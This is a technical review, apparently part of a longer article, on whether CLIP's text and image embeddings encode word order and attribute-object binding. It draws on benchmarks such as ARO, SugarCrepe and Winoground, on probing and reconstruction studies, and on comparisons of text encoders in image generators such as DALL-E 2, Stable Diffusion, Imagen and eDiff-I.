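Since CLIP's training batches rarely contain hard negatives, CLIP can usually find the right caption from its words, without using their order. To measure how well this works, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in every COCO test caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the is grass horse the", and had CLIP find each image's caption.

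CLIP's first choice was correct for 50.3% of the images with the original captions and 34.1% with shuffled captions. Some of that drop may have come from the strangeness of the shuffled text rather than the lost structure, since CLIP's training captions were mostly readable. So a model can get at least two-thirds of CLIP's success at this task without using word order, and CLIP's training rewards essentially the same task.

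If this explanation is right, adding captions that differ only in word order should change what CLIP learns. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and gave every true caption a hard negative, made by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives or other phrases. They also added a similar-looking image for each image in the batch, with its own captions. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved on all four tests:

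| | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 62% | 71% |
| Relation | 63% | 81% |
| Order (COCO) | 46% | 86% |
| Order (Flickr30k) | 59% | 91% |

The paper gives two slightly different relation scores for CLIP, which is why the score here is higher than the 59% above. In the lower set of figures, fine-tuning on COCO without hard negatives raised CLIP from 59% to 64%, and adding them raised it to 80%. Most of the gain therefore came from the hard negatives in the batch rather than from more training on COCO. But NegCLIP scored only 50% on left and right, so swapped captions didn't fix placement.

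### Wrong captions that sound wrong

NegCLIP's gains are less impressive than they look, because many of the wrong captions in these tests, such as one that says grass is eating a horse, are recognisable as wrong without the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried two "blind" models that read only the captions, one estimating how plausible a statement is and the other how grammatical it is. Choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption beat 17 versions of CLIP on nine of the ten tasks they examined, which came from ARO and two similar benchmarks.

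Hsieh and colleagues then built a test without these clues. They had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, and checked by hand that each one was false for its image. They then removed examples until the plausibility and grammar models scored the wrong caption higher as often as the right one, which left 7,512 examples. For a photograph of a man swinging a tennis racket while a group of people watches, the wrong caption now has the group swinging the racket and the man watching. They left out captions with an added "no" or "not", because the word itself would reveal which caption was wrong.

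Koishigarina and colleagues report that on this test CLIP chose the right caption 80% of the time when the wrong one had a word replaced, 73% when it had something added, and 62% when it had two elements swapped. Guessing would score 50%. CLIP is weakest on swaps, where knowing only which words a caption contains helps least, so the main result of the matching tests still holds with the clues removed.

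The objection is a poor explanation for low scores, because a caption that sounds wrong makes the task easier, and CLIP still did badly. A model also can't do well on Winoground by ignoring the images. Each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so such a model always fails one of the two comparisons and gets a text score of zero.

The objection is more serious for claims of improvement. NegCLIP's training used many nonsensical captions as negatives, so the model could have learnt to give nonsense a low score. In Koishigarina and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on the COCO order test, where the wrong captions are scrambled, but by only 13 on SugarCrepe's swaps. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had greatly overstated the benefit of this kind of training.

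### Recovering the caption from its vector

A wrong match between an image and a caption may come from CLIP's image encoder rather than its text encoder. To test the text encoder without images, Kamath and colleagues froze it and trained a T5-based decoder to reconstruct each caption from its pooled embedding alone. If the decoder succeeds, the embedding must contain the caption's structure.

The training text came from a collection of three million web captions. For the test, Kamath and colleagues wrote 18,100 prompts from templates and paired the nouns at random, so a decoder couldn't produce "a crab lifting a rhino" from general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of exact reconstructions for a larger CLIP (ViT-L/14, the version used in Stable Diffusion v1), a smaller CLIP whose text encoder began as the language model RoBERTa, and Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained only on text.

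| Type of caption | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP with RoBERTa | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 81.8 | 17.0 | 91.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 48.4 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6 | 24.0 | 32.8 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 37.2 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 17.8 | 34.0 | 44.8 |
| a cat on the right and a dog on the left | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| two orange cats | 14.8 | 4.6 | 56.6 |
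| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| a cat that is not orange | 10.4 | 43.8 | 32.8 |

A single vector can hold enough information to reconstruct most captions. Kamath and colleagues also trained a T5 encoder to make its captions recoverable, and excluding prompts with numbers or negation, the decoder reconstructed 92.9% of them, compared with 28.5% for CLIP ViT-L/14. Prior training on text seems to help a good deal with negation, which is probably rarer in image captions than in ordinary writing.

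Exact reconstruction is a strict test, though, and some of the failures have little to do with structure. The decoder often turned CLIP's vector for "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which counts as a failure even though the number and the noun are right. It also tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". The low counting scores are therefore poor evidence that CLIP's vector has lost the number. The scores may be low partly because the decoder learnt to produce text that resembles web captions.

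To test whether CLIP fails to match captions to images when the decoder can't recover the captions, Kamath and colleagues made 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". They scored CLIP as in Winoground. When the decoder got at least one caption wrong, the larger CLIP failed the text score 83% of the time, close to the 75% expected from guessing. When the decoder got both captions right, CLIP still failed 47% of the time. In those cases the text vectors contained the distinction, but CLIP's comparison with the images did not capture it.

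### Reading one colour at a time

Koishigarina and colleagues (ICLR 2026) studied that kind of failure in scenes with two objects. Their first dataset, made with the tools of the older CLEVR benchmark, shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The second, PUG:SPAR, shows two animals with unusual colours or textures. The animal on the left is always blue or grassy, and the one on the right is always red or stony. Because a classifier could exploit this pattern, they made a third dataset, PUG:SPARE, in which any of eight colours can appear on either side.

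Three tests used the same CLIP model. In the first, CLIP had to choose between an image's true caption and one with the attributes swapped. In the second, a separate linear probe for each object was trained to predict that object's attribute from either the pooled text vector or the image vector. The third repeated the matching test after applying a learned linear map to the text vectors.

| Dataset | Matching | Probe on text | Probe on images | Matching with the linear map |
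|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The matching scores are barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. (Another table in the paper gives 0.58, 0.53 and 0.50 for the test images alone.) Yet the probes on the text vectors make almost no mistakes. As the number of CLEVR objects increased to ten, probe accuracy stayed above 0.8 on text but fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 on images.

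The two results are compatible because CLIP's comparison uses only part of what is in the vectors. Let u be the image vector, t₁ the vector of the true caption and t₂ the vector of the swapped one. Ignoring differences in length, the true caption wins if

u · (t₁ − t₂) > 0

The difference t₁ − t₂ can be large and regular enough for a probe to read the colours from it. But if it is roughly at right angles to the image vector, their dot product is close to zero and the two captions get almost the same score.

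Koishigarina and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch by comparing the weights of the text and image probes. Their cosine similarity was only 0.09 to 0.20, so text and images mostly encode the pairing along different directions. The linear map raised the cosine similarity to 0.65 to 0.78.

The map is a matrix A that multiplies each text vector, so the score becomes u · (A t). For the version of CLIP in the table, A has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million parameters in the whole model. Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders and trained only A, using the contrastive loss with swapped captions as hard negatives. The improved matching therefore confirms that the pairing was already in the text vectors.

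On the synthetic datasets, the map worked nearly as well without added hard negatives, scoring 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90. CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so ordinary batches will often include captions with the same words paired differently. On ARO's photographs, the map scored 0.64 on attribution without hard negatives, compared with 0.63 for a smaller version of unmodified CLIP. Both results fit the explanation that contrastive training leads a model to use word order only when that helps tell apart the captions in a batch.

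With hard negatives, the map improved performance on photographs too, but not equally on all tests:

| | CLIP | CLIP with the linear map | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attribution | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ARO relation | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The map does about as well as NegCLIP, which retrains the whole model. But neither does much better than CLIP on attribution, the test closest to the synthetic one. The near-perfect synthetic results may therefore depend on simple scenes with few objects and colours. They don't establish that every pairing in an ordinary caption can be recovered as easily from CLIP's vectors.

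### Two limits on the probe result

The first limit is that the probe was tested on new combinations of two objects, not on new pairings of attribute and object. Koishigarina and colleagues say each pairing appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, but their appendix shows that they split the data by combination. "Brown cube and blue sphere" could be in the training set and "brown cube and red cylinder" in the test set, so the probe could learn how a vector encodes "brown cube". It had to, because a classifier can't learn to answer "brown" for cubes without any examples of brown cubes.

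*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) used a harder split of similar scenes, in which some pairings, such as a brown cube, never appeared in training. Koishigarina and colleagues trained their map on that dataset and got 1.29%, compared with 0.25% for the fine-tuned CLIP in the earlier work. When they reshuffled the data so that every pairing appeared in training, the map got 94.3%. Guessing among a handful of captions would score well above 1%, so the models must have systematically ranked wrong captions above the right one, probably captions with pairings they had already seen. The map has therefore not learnt a general rule for attaching any colour to any object, which a prompt like "a green bagel" would need.

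The second limit comes from the control, in which Koishigarina and colleagues reset CLIP's text encoder to random weights and trained it only to identify which colours a caption contains and in what proportions. This task never required connecting a colour with an object, yet probes on the encoder's vectors still predicted the object's colour correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the equivalent image encoder.

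That 85% is more than a true bag of words could allow. Suppose the bag contains "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". The best a probe can do for the cube is to pick one of the two colours, and it will be right half the time. In CLEVR the two objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, and then the answer is certain. The ceiling for an exact bag of words is therefore

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.56

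The control encoder must have kept much of the pairing even though its training didn't require any. This isn't very surprising, because a transformer processes words in order and nothing in this training penalised it for passing the order on. Probes on CLIP's text vectors make almost no errors, compared with 15% for the control. But the fair baseline for CLIP is the control's accuracy of 0.85, not the 0.12 expected from guessing among eight colours. Much of what the probe finds in CLIP may be a by-product of the architecture.

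For a generator, the origin of the information doesn't matter as long as it is in the vectors, but the control matters for claims about what CLIP has learnt. A probe can recover the pairing even from an encoder trained only to list colours, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the encoder uses the pairing.

### Can one shared space do everything?

Koishigarina and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP needs better alignment between its text and image vectors. Kang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Is CLIP Ideal?*, they argue from geometry that a single space shared by images and text cannot meet all its requirements at once, however good the training.

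A small example shows how two demands can conflict. Take an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, and let r, c, b and s be the unit vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere". If the image should match all four words as well as possible, its vector u should maximise

u · r + u · c + u · b + u · s = u · (r + c + b + s)

The best unit vector, m, points in the same direction as the sum. An image of a blue cube and a red sphere must match the same four words, so its best vector is also m. Perfect recognition of the parts therefore gives the two images the same vector, and no caption can distinguish them.

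The conflict is real, but a compromise can be cheap. Add a direction w at right angles to m and to all four words, and give the two images the vectors

u₁ = (m + δw) / √(1 + δ²) and u₂ = (m − δw) / √(1 + δ²)

With δ = 0.3, the similarity of the images to the four words falls by only about 4%. If each true caption has the same vector as its image, the cosine between them is 1, and the cosine between the image and the swapped caption is 0.83, so the two captions are easy to tell apart. In this example, the vectors can't be exactly optimal for both demands, but they can do well on both. A realistic vocabulary is harder, because far more pairings have to share a few hundred dimensions.

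The probe results don't test this argument, because a probe can use a different direction for every question and is applied to text and image vectors separately. The linear map is a better test because the match still depends on a single product of one caption vector and one image vector. With the mapped vectors, the correct caption also ranked first among all captions in the CLEVR dataset 93% of the time, up from 36% for CLIP. So one shared space can be enough to identify the contents of a simple scene and bind its colours, at least approximately.

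Broader demands appear to involve trade-offs. After Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map on COCO, CLIP's accuracy at classifying single objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 0.56 to 0.46. Training for colours left the score on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, at 0.31, and it reached 0.54 only when they trained a map on spatial examples. The geometric argument would predict such trade-offs, but the training data could also explain them. The COCO map learnt from whole captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives, whereas ImageNet's labels name one object.

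### From the pooled embedding to the tokens

All these tests use CLIP's pooled embedding, whereas most image generators use token embeddings. This difference matters more for interpreting the tests CLIP fails than the ones it passes.

Stable Diffusion v1 doesn't use CLIP's pooled embedding, but its U-Net receives the end-marker vector, from which CLIP computes that embedding with a single linear map. A linear probe can therefore recover from the U-Net's input anything it can recover from the pooled embedding. For simple captions like those in CLEVR, the pairing of colours with objects reaches the generator.

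Information that cannot be recovered from the pooled embedding may still be present in the vectors of other tokens. For example, the phrase "to the left of" may be lost at the end marker but remain in the vectors for "left" or "dog". The contrastive loss depends on the final-layer vector at the end marker and not on those of the other tokens, so it gives little guidance about what the other vectors contain. They could contain more information than the pooled embedding or arrange it differently, and a matching test would not reveal either.

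The poor alignment between CLIP's text and image vectors doesn't automatically carry over to image generators either. It is a serious problem for DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from CLIP image vectors and mixes up colours when it reconstructs a picture from one. But the U-Net in Stable Diffusion v1 never compares its prompt with a CLIP image vector. Its cross-attention computes keys and values from the token embeddings using its own linear maps, learnt during denoising training. In principle, these maps could do the same job as Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix.

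## What do images drawn from an embedding show about it?

A linear probe tests only for the property it was trained to detect. Researchers can also give the embedding to an image generator and look at what it draws. One picture can show many properties at once, so they don't have to guess in advance what the embedding might contain. The drawback is that a generator always draws a complete picture, so it fills in whatever the embedding leaves open, usually with what was common in its training images.

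### Redrawing a picture from its CLIP vector

DALL-E 2 suits this kind of test because its generator learned to draw from CLIP's image vectors. Ramesh and colleagues could therefore skip the prompt and start from an existing picture:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a single vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. The generator draws a new picture from that vector, with some randomness.
3. They repeat the second step several times and compare the results.

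Researchers can draw several new pictures from one image's embedding and treat whatever stays the same as information the embedding held, and whatever changes as information it did not. In redrawings of a surrealist painting, the clock and the style stayed the same while smaller details changed.

To get variations of a picture, Ramesh and colleagues add fresh noise while the generator draws. They can also run the generator backwards to find the noise from which it would reproduce the original picture. That noise contains the details missing from the vector, so an exact copy is no evidence about CLIP.

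Images drawn from a CLIP embedding can show content that CLIP's label matching misses. In one case, the original picture was an apple with the word "iPod" over it. Given three labels to choose from, CLIP assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. Yet the generator usually drew apples from the embedding of this picture and never drew an iPod. Nothing would make the generator draw apples by default, so the embedding must have contained the apple.

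Binding came out much worse. Ramesh and colleagues show three pictures they chose as difficult cases. When two of these are redrawn, the colours of two objects swap, and when the third is redrawn, the relative size of the objects is unreliable. They suggest that this happens because the CLIP vector "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". They don't report how often the swaps occur.

### The comparison with GLIDE

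The DALL-E 2 paper's other evidence is a comparison with GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that draws from the caption without a CLIP vector. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 had more trouble than GLIDE giving each cube the right colour, but the paper shows this only with sample images from that one prompt. In a broader test, people judged DALL-E 2's image a better match to the caption than GLIDE's 45.3% of the time (±3 points), but that test didn't measure binding separately.

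When DALL-E 2 draws from a caption, the error could also come from the prior, which predicts the image vector. Redrawn pictures start from the vector of an actual picture and don't involve the prior, so they are better evidence about the embedding.

The comparison also suggests that the generator may be partly responsible for the binding errors. The text pathway that did so little for binding in DALL-E 2 came from GLIDE. If this pathway lets GLIDE put the colours on the right cubes more often, DALL-E 2's generator probably received useful information and failed to use it. During training, Ramesh and colleagues withheld the caption from the generator half the time but withheld the CLIP vector much less often, which may have led the generator to rely on the vector.

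### What a right or wrong picture proves

Take two prompts, "a green bird and a black bear" and "a black bird and a green bear". They contain the same words, but black bears are common in photographs and green bears are not. The table gives invented but plausible chances that the picture has the right colours:

| | Green bird, black bear | Black bird, green bear |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding contains the pairing, and the generator can use it | 95% | 95% |
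| The embedding contains the pairing, but the generator can't use it | 90% | 2% |
| The embedding doesn't contain the pairing | 90% | 2% |

A correct picture of the black bear is almost no evidence of a usable pairing. It is only 95/90, or 1.06, times as likely with a usable pairing as without one, because the generator would usually draw the bear correctly anyway. A correct picture of the green bear is 95/2, or 47.5, times as likely. If the odds of a usable pairing start out even, a correct black bear raises its probability to 51%, and a correct green bear raises it to 98%.

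Suppose the generator draws a green bird and a black bear for the second prompt. This is strong evidence against the first row of the table, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two, because the generator would fail 98% of the time under either. A wrong picture therefore doesn't show that the information was absent from the embedding.

Using both prompts gives a better test. As with the cube and sphere prompts earlier, identical embeddings would limit the success rates, here to a total of 100%. In the table, the rates total 92% without a usable pairing and 190% with one. A total clearly above 100% would show that the embedding distinguishes the prompts, however strong the generator's biases are.

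*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), which redraws images from the inner layers of vision models, states that what is missing from a redrawn image reflects the encoder's omissions only if the network that draws it is "sufficiently powerful". This is hard to establish for a single encoder, but it matters less when comparing encoders. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related families of image encoders that, by their account, differ only in their training objective. They concluded that training on image-based tasks preserves significantly more of the image than contrastive training does. A general weakness in the redrawing method should affect both families, so it is less likely to explain the difference.

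### The DALL-E 2 hypothesis against the probes

DALL-E 2 may swap colours when it redraws a picture because CLIP's image vector doesn't record which colour belongs to which object, or because the generator can't use that information. Koishigarina and colleagues used linear probes to recover the pairing almost perfectly from CLIP's image vectors, which supports the second explanation, at least for simple scenes. The gap between CLIP and the bag-of-words control is about 30 points for images, twice as large as for text, so the architecture alone is a less convincing explanation here.

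They also tested CLIP on crowded scenes. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contained one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes is the same with or without the red sphere, because "red" and "sphere" are already on it. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors still detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects, where guessing would give 50%. With an untrained version of CLIP, the classifier did no better than guessing. A vector that recorded the number of red objects and the number of spheres could also pass this test, since the red sphere adds one to both, but with 35 objects those counts would have to be very precise.

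These results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, that CLIP's image vector doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. The word "explicitly" allows a weaker form, in which the vector records the pairing but DALL-E 2's generator didn't learn to use it. That would not be surprising, because Koishigarina and colleagues trained each probe only on the colour of one kind of object, whereas the generator learned to remove noise from pictures of every kind, and knowing the usual colours of things would have been enough for much of that task.

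The pairing may also take up only a small part of the vector. Ramesh and colleagues redrew pictures from CLIP vectors, keeping only the 20 to 320 directions along which such vectors vary most. With few directions, a picture showed roughly the right kind of thing. One showed food and perhaps a container, and its tomatoes and bottle became recognisable only when more directions were kept. If the pairing of colours lies among the minor directions, a probe could still find it easily while a generator gained little from it, but they didn't test this for colours.

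The conflict isn't fully settled, because the two groups used different versions of CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues probed a version whose vectors have 768 numbers instead of 1,024, and they used computer-generated scenes. Their probes also did much worse on images with many objects, where the vector may have lost some of the pairing. A direct test would probe and generate images from the same vectors.

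### One word in two roles

In ordinary language, a word has one role in any given reading of a sentence. A "bat" may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but not both at once, and in "a fish and a gold ingot" the word "gold" describes only the ingot. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that DALL-E 2 often breaks this rule. They generated 12 images for each prompt and, for two of the three effects, compared them with images from a slightly changed prompt:

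| Effect | Example | Images with the effect | Images from the changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word appears in two senses | "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" shows the animal and a baseball bat | 80.3% | – |
| One word describes two objects | "A fish and a gold ingot" shows a golden fish | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| The name of one object also describes another | "A seal is opening a letter" shows a sealed letter | 92.5% | 6.6% |

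The changed prompts test whether a particular word caused the error. DALL-E 2 might draw golden fish by default, but "a fish and an ingot", which leaves out "gold", produced none in 12 images. So the word "gold" caused the colour of the fish.

Another of their prompts is "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site". DALL-E 2 drew both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, although the word "crane" isn't in the prompt. It didn't draw both when the prompt was "a bird and a construction site". An unordered list of the prompt's words can't explain this by itself. The system must have combined the description into something close to "crane" and then drawn both meanings. Rassin and colleagues leave open whether the encoder or the generator is responsible.

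Rassin and colleagues wrote these prompts to provoke the effect, so the percentages aren't error rates for everyday use. Of the 17 words they tested for double senses, only "bass" and "date" appeared in both senses without added context. The effect seems rare in newer models when the prompt is a single word. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested 171 ambiguous words on 11 open models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and people judged 95% of the images to be free of double senses. These prompts lacked the leading context that Rassin and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show how much the models have improved.

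White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, looked for the cause in Stable Diffusion, where they could change the embedding directly. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated images from the result. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. They report only pairs already seen to work, so the 41.5% is not typical of all pairs. "Cat" and "dog", for example, produced a hybrid animal.

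Colours behaved differently. Averaging "a wall painted red" with "a wall painted blue" usually gave a wall in one of the colours and something else, such as a door, in the other. Both prompts mention only a wall, so the generator itself added the object that took the second colour.

White and Cotterell also argue that CLIP's vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of its meanings. They estimated a direction for each meaning of "bat" from handwritten sentences, then edited the vector to remove one meaning and strengthen the other. The images shifted towards the chosen meaning. This only partly supports the sum, because adding the direction for "animal" could produce more animals even if the original vector had no component in that direction. White and Cotterell also found that vectors from ambiguous sentences usually pointed away from both directions, which a simple sum does not easily explain.

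The paper's explanation of the generator's role is more convincing. A translation model that receives an ambiguous vector has to output one French word for "bat", and its later words follow from that choice. A diffusion model removes a little noise at each step and never has to settle on one meaning, so both meanings can influence the picture until the end.

### Drawing from the middle of a text encoder

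A text encoder has many layers, and the generator normally receives only the output of the last. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stopped the encoder early and drew pictures from what it had computed so far. If h^l is the set of token vectors after layer l, the picture is

I = Diff(ln(h^l))

where Diff is the unchanged image generator and ln is the encoder's final normalisation step, which rescales the vectors. Without this step the pictures were meaningless.

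Toker and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They drew pictures from every fourth layer with four random seeds, and had people and GPT-4V check the contents. Their main results cover only prompts that the full system drew correctly. For T5, which has about 24 layers, simple prompts came out right much earlier than complex ones:

| Type of prompt | Layers at which correct pictures emerge | Example |
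|---|---|---|
| One object | 4–16 | "A cow", by layer 8 |
| One coloured object | 16–20 | "A yellow dolphin", at layer 16 |
| Two coloured objects | 20–24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut", at layer 24 |

Before that point, the images often contained the right parts in the wrong arrangement. For a prompt with a raccoon and a blue rocket, they contained both objects and some blue, but the rocket turned blue only at the last layer. "A cake on a cloud" gave a cake decorated with a cloud at layer 8 and clouds as frosting at layer 20. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts". CLIP showed a similar progression, but its two objects tended to appear before both colours, while with T5 the colours often came first.

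Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, so any information about the prompt in the last layer must also have been in the earlier ones. When layer 8 gives a wrong picture and layer 24 a correct one, the pairing was already present at layer 8, but in a form the generator couldn't use, because the generator was trained on only the final layer and its cross-attention ignores the order of the vectors. The experiment therefore shows the layer at which the encoder makes the pairing usable by this generator.

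Toker and colleagues also compared which of two nouns from the same caption appeared at an earlier layer. In "a bowl of soup", "bowl" is the main noun and "soup" depends on it grammatically. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each noun appeared first. In the remaining cases, both appeared at the same layer.

| | T5: first noun earlier | T5: second noun earlier | CLIP: first noun earlier | CLIP: second noun earlier |
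|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main noun comes first | 50.8 | 33.9 | 58.4 | 23.8 |
| The main noun comes second | 35.5 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 27.9 |

With T5, the main noun tended to appear earlier wherever it stood in the caption, while with CLIP the first noun tended to appear earlier whatever its grammatical role. Toker and colleagues suggest that T5 encodes syntax better because it was trained on language. The difference might also come from the encoders' design, since CLIP's encoding of a word can't depend on the words after it. Each group had only 40 captions.

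The failures are more informative about where errors arise. Among prompts with one coloured object, or with one object in or on another, about 80% of the failures had a correct picture at some earlier layer. In those cases the generator could draw the scene, and the encoder's later layers made the picture worse. The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happens, though, because a failure is counted even if only one earlier layer gave a correct picture by chance. If each of six earlier layers independently had a 20% chance of doing so, 74% of failures would be counted.

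Prompts with two coloured objects failed most often, and fewer of these failures had a correct picture at an earlier layer. Toker and colleagues found two patterns among the prompts that failed on at least 75% of attempts. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", each object had the right colour at some layer, but the final picture didn't combine them. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. In 40% of the failures with T5 and 70% of those with CLIP, at least one object didn't have the right colour at any layer.

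Toker and colleagues suspect that "black bear" is a common phrase in the training data. A bias toward black bears could come from the encoder or the generator, and the pictures can't show which. Drawing "a green bear" on its own would at least show whether the generator can produce one. The higher figure for CLIP could also come from either component, because Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd differ in both.

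*Follow the Flow* (2025) controls for guessing by comparing two pictures. It draws the first from only the vectors for one item in a prompt, such as a tree, and the second from the same words encoded without the rest of the prompt. If a lake appears only in the first picture, the information must have come from the surrounding words. Another item from the prompt showed up this way for 11% of the tokens, sometimes when the two items had no direct grammatical connection. For the other 89%, the vectors may contain nothing about the other items, or nothing that the generator can draw.

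## What changes when the text encoder is replaced?

If CLIP's text encoder causes the errors, replacing it should remove them. The direct test is to train the same image generator several times on the same data, with a different text encoder each time. Even then, CLIP, T5 and language models differ in size, training text and maximum prompt length, so if another encoder does better, contrastive training may not be the reason CLIP did worse.

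### The first swaps

Google compared text encoders while developing Imagen. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained 300-million-parameter generators with different frozen encoders: CLIP, five sizes of T5, and BERT, an older language model. On captions from COCO, the largest T5, T5-XXL, only matched CLIP. Smaller T5s did worse than T5-XXL, so they presumably did worse than CLIP too. But COCO's captions are simple, and one of the two measures was CLIP's own similarity score, which is poor at detecting errors in binding, counting, placement and negation.

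The small generators did badly on the harder DrawBench prompts with any encoder. Saharia and colleagues therefore trained two larger ones, each with a billion parameters, one using T5-XXL and the other CLIP. Raters compared sets of eight images and preferred those from the T5-XXL model for how well they matched the prompt in all 11 categories, including colours, counting and positions. Saharia and colleagues concluded that language models encode complex prompts better than contrastively trained encoders do.

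I think the result supports a weaker conclusion. T5-XXL's encoder has 4.6 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as the 124 million that Spingarn and colleagues give for CLIP. The 11 categories also include rare words, misspellings and written text, where word order is hardly the main difficulty. An advantage in every category seems more likely to come from a generally better encoder than from fixing one specific defect.

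*eDiff-I* (2022), an NVIDIA model, gave one generator both T5-XXL and CLIP. Training blanked each embedding at random, so either encoder could later be switched off without retraining. On COCO, T5 alone and CLIP alone did about equally well. On the longer captions of Visual Genome, T5 alone did better than CLIP alone. Using both encoders worked best on both datasets. These results again rely on CLIP's similarity score and a measure of image quality, neither of which separates a wrong colour from a wrong count. The training data had also been filtered using CLIP, which may have favoured CLIP in the comparison.

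Stable Diffusion 3 allows the same kind of test. Esser and colleagues trained it with two CLIP encoders and T5, blanking each one 46.3% of the time. If the blanking was independent, the generator worked from the two CLIP encoders alone in about 13% of training (0.537² × 0.463), so it had some practice without T5. Esser and colleagues then removed T5 from the finished model and had people compare the images with those from the full model. A win rate of 50% would mean that the removal made no difference:

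| Judged on | Win rate without T5 |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | 50% |
| Fit to the prompt | 46% |
| Written text in the image | 38% |

T5 mattered most for written text and very detailed prompts. Its overall effect was much smaller than Imagen's results would suggest, but the two tests differ in several ways. Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP encoders, its generator is a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, and the prompts were different. The 46% is also an average over all prompts. If only a few described unusual combinations of colours and objects, T5 could matter a lot for binding and barely affect the average.

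*ELLA* (2024) adds a language model to an already trained image generator. A small network, the connector, converts the language model's token vectors into a fixed number of vectors for the generator to use. The language model and the generator stay frozen while the connector is trained. *ELLA* tests T5-XL, TinyLlama and LLaMA-2 13B as the language model.

The connector also receives the current denoising step, because the generator relies on the text more at some stages than at others. In the *eDiff-I* experiments, switching to a different prompt for the last 7% of denoising left the image unchanged, while switching during the first 40% changed it completely.

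If a frozen generator draws a scene correctly with the connector but not with CLIP, it was already able to draw that scene. The improvement may not come from the language model, though, because the connector can also learn to process some of the language. Separating their contributions would require training the same connector on CLIP's token embeddings.

### Twelve encoders and one generator

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough comparison of text encoders in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 models with 12 text encoders. Each model used the Stable Diffusion 2 U-Net, which has about 866 million parameters, and trained for 800,000 steps on the same 46 million image-caption pairs. Apart from the encoder, the models differed only in a linear layer that converted each encoder's vectors to the same number of dimensions.

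They tested the models on GenAI-Bench, whose 1,600 prompts are tagged with the skills they require. They scored the images with VQAScore, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects GPT-4o's confidence that the image fits the prompt. The "differentiation" tag marks prompts that require the model to distinguish between similar things, such as "A larger gorilla hands a smaller mechanical monkey a banana".

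| Text encoder | Scene | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (354 million parameters) | 0.731 | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.529 | 0.480 | 0.425 |
| T5-XXL (4.7 billion) | 0.809 | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.677 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B, last layer | 0.763 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.576 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| Mistral-7B, all layers | 0.837 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.699 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
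| bge-Gemma2 (9 billion), all layers | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.712 | 0.744 |

T5 beats CLIP in every category, by far more than the random variation of about 0.004. But larger, newer language models don't always beat T5. Mistral-7B did worse than T5 when the generator received only the output of its last layer, which is the usual arrangement. It did better than T5 when Wang and colleagues normalised the vectors from all its layers and averaged them.

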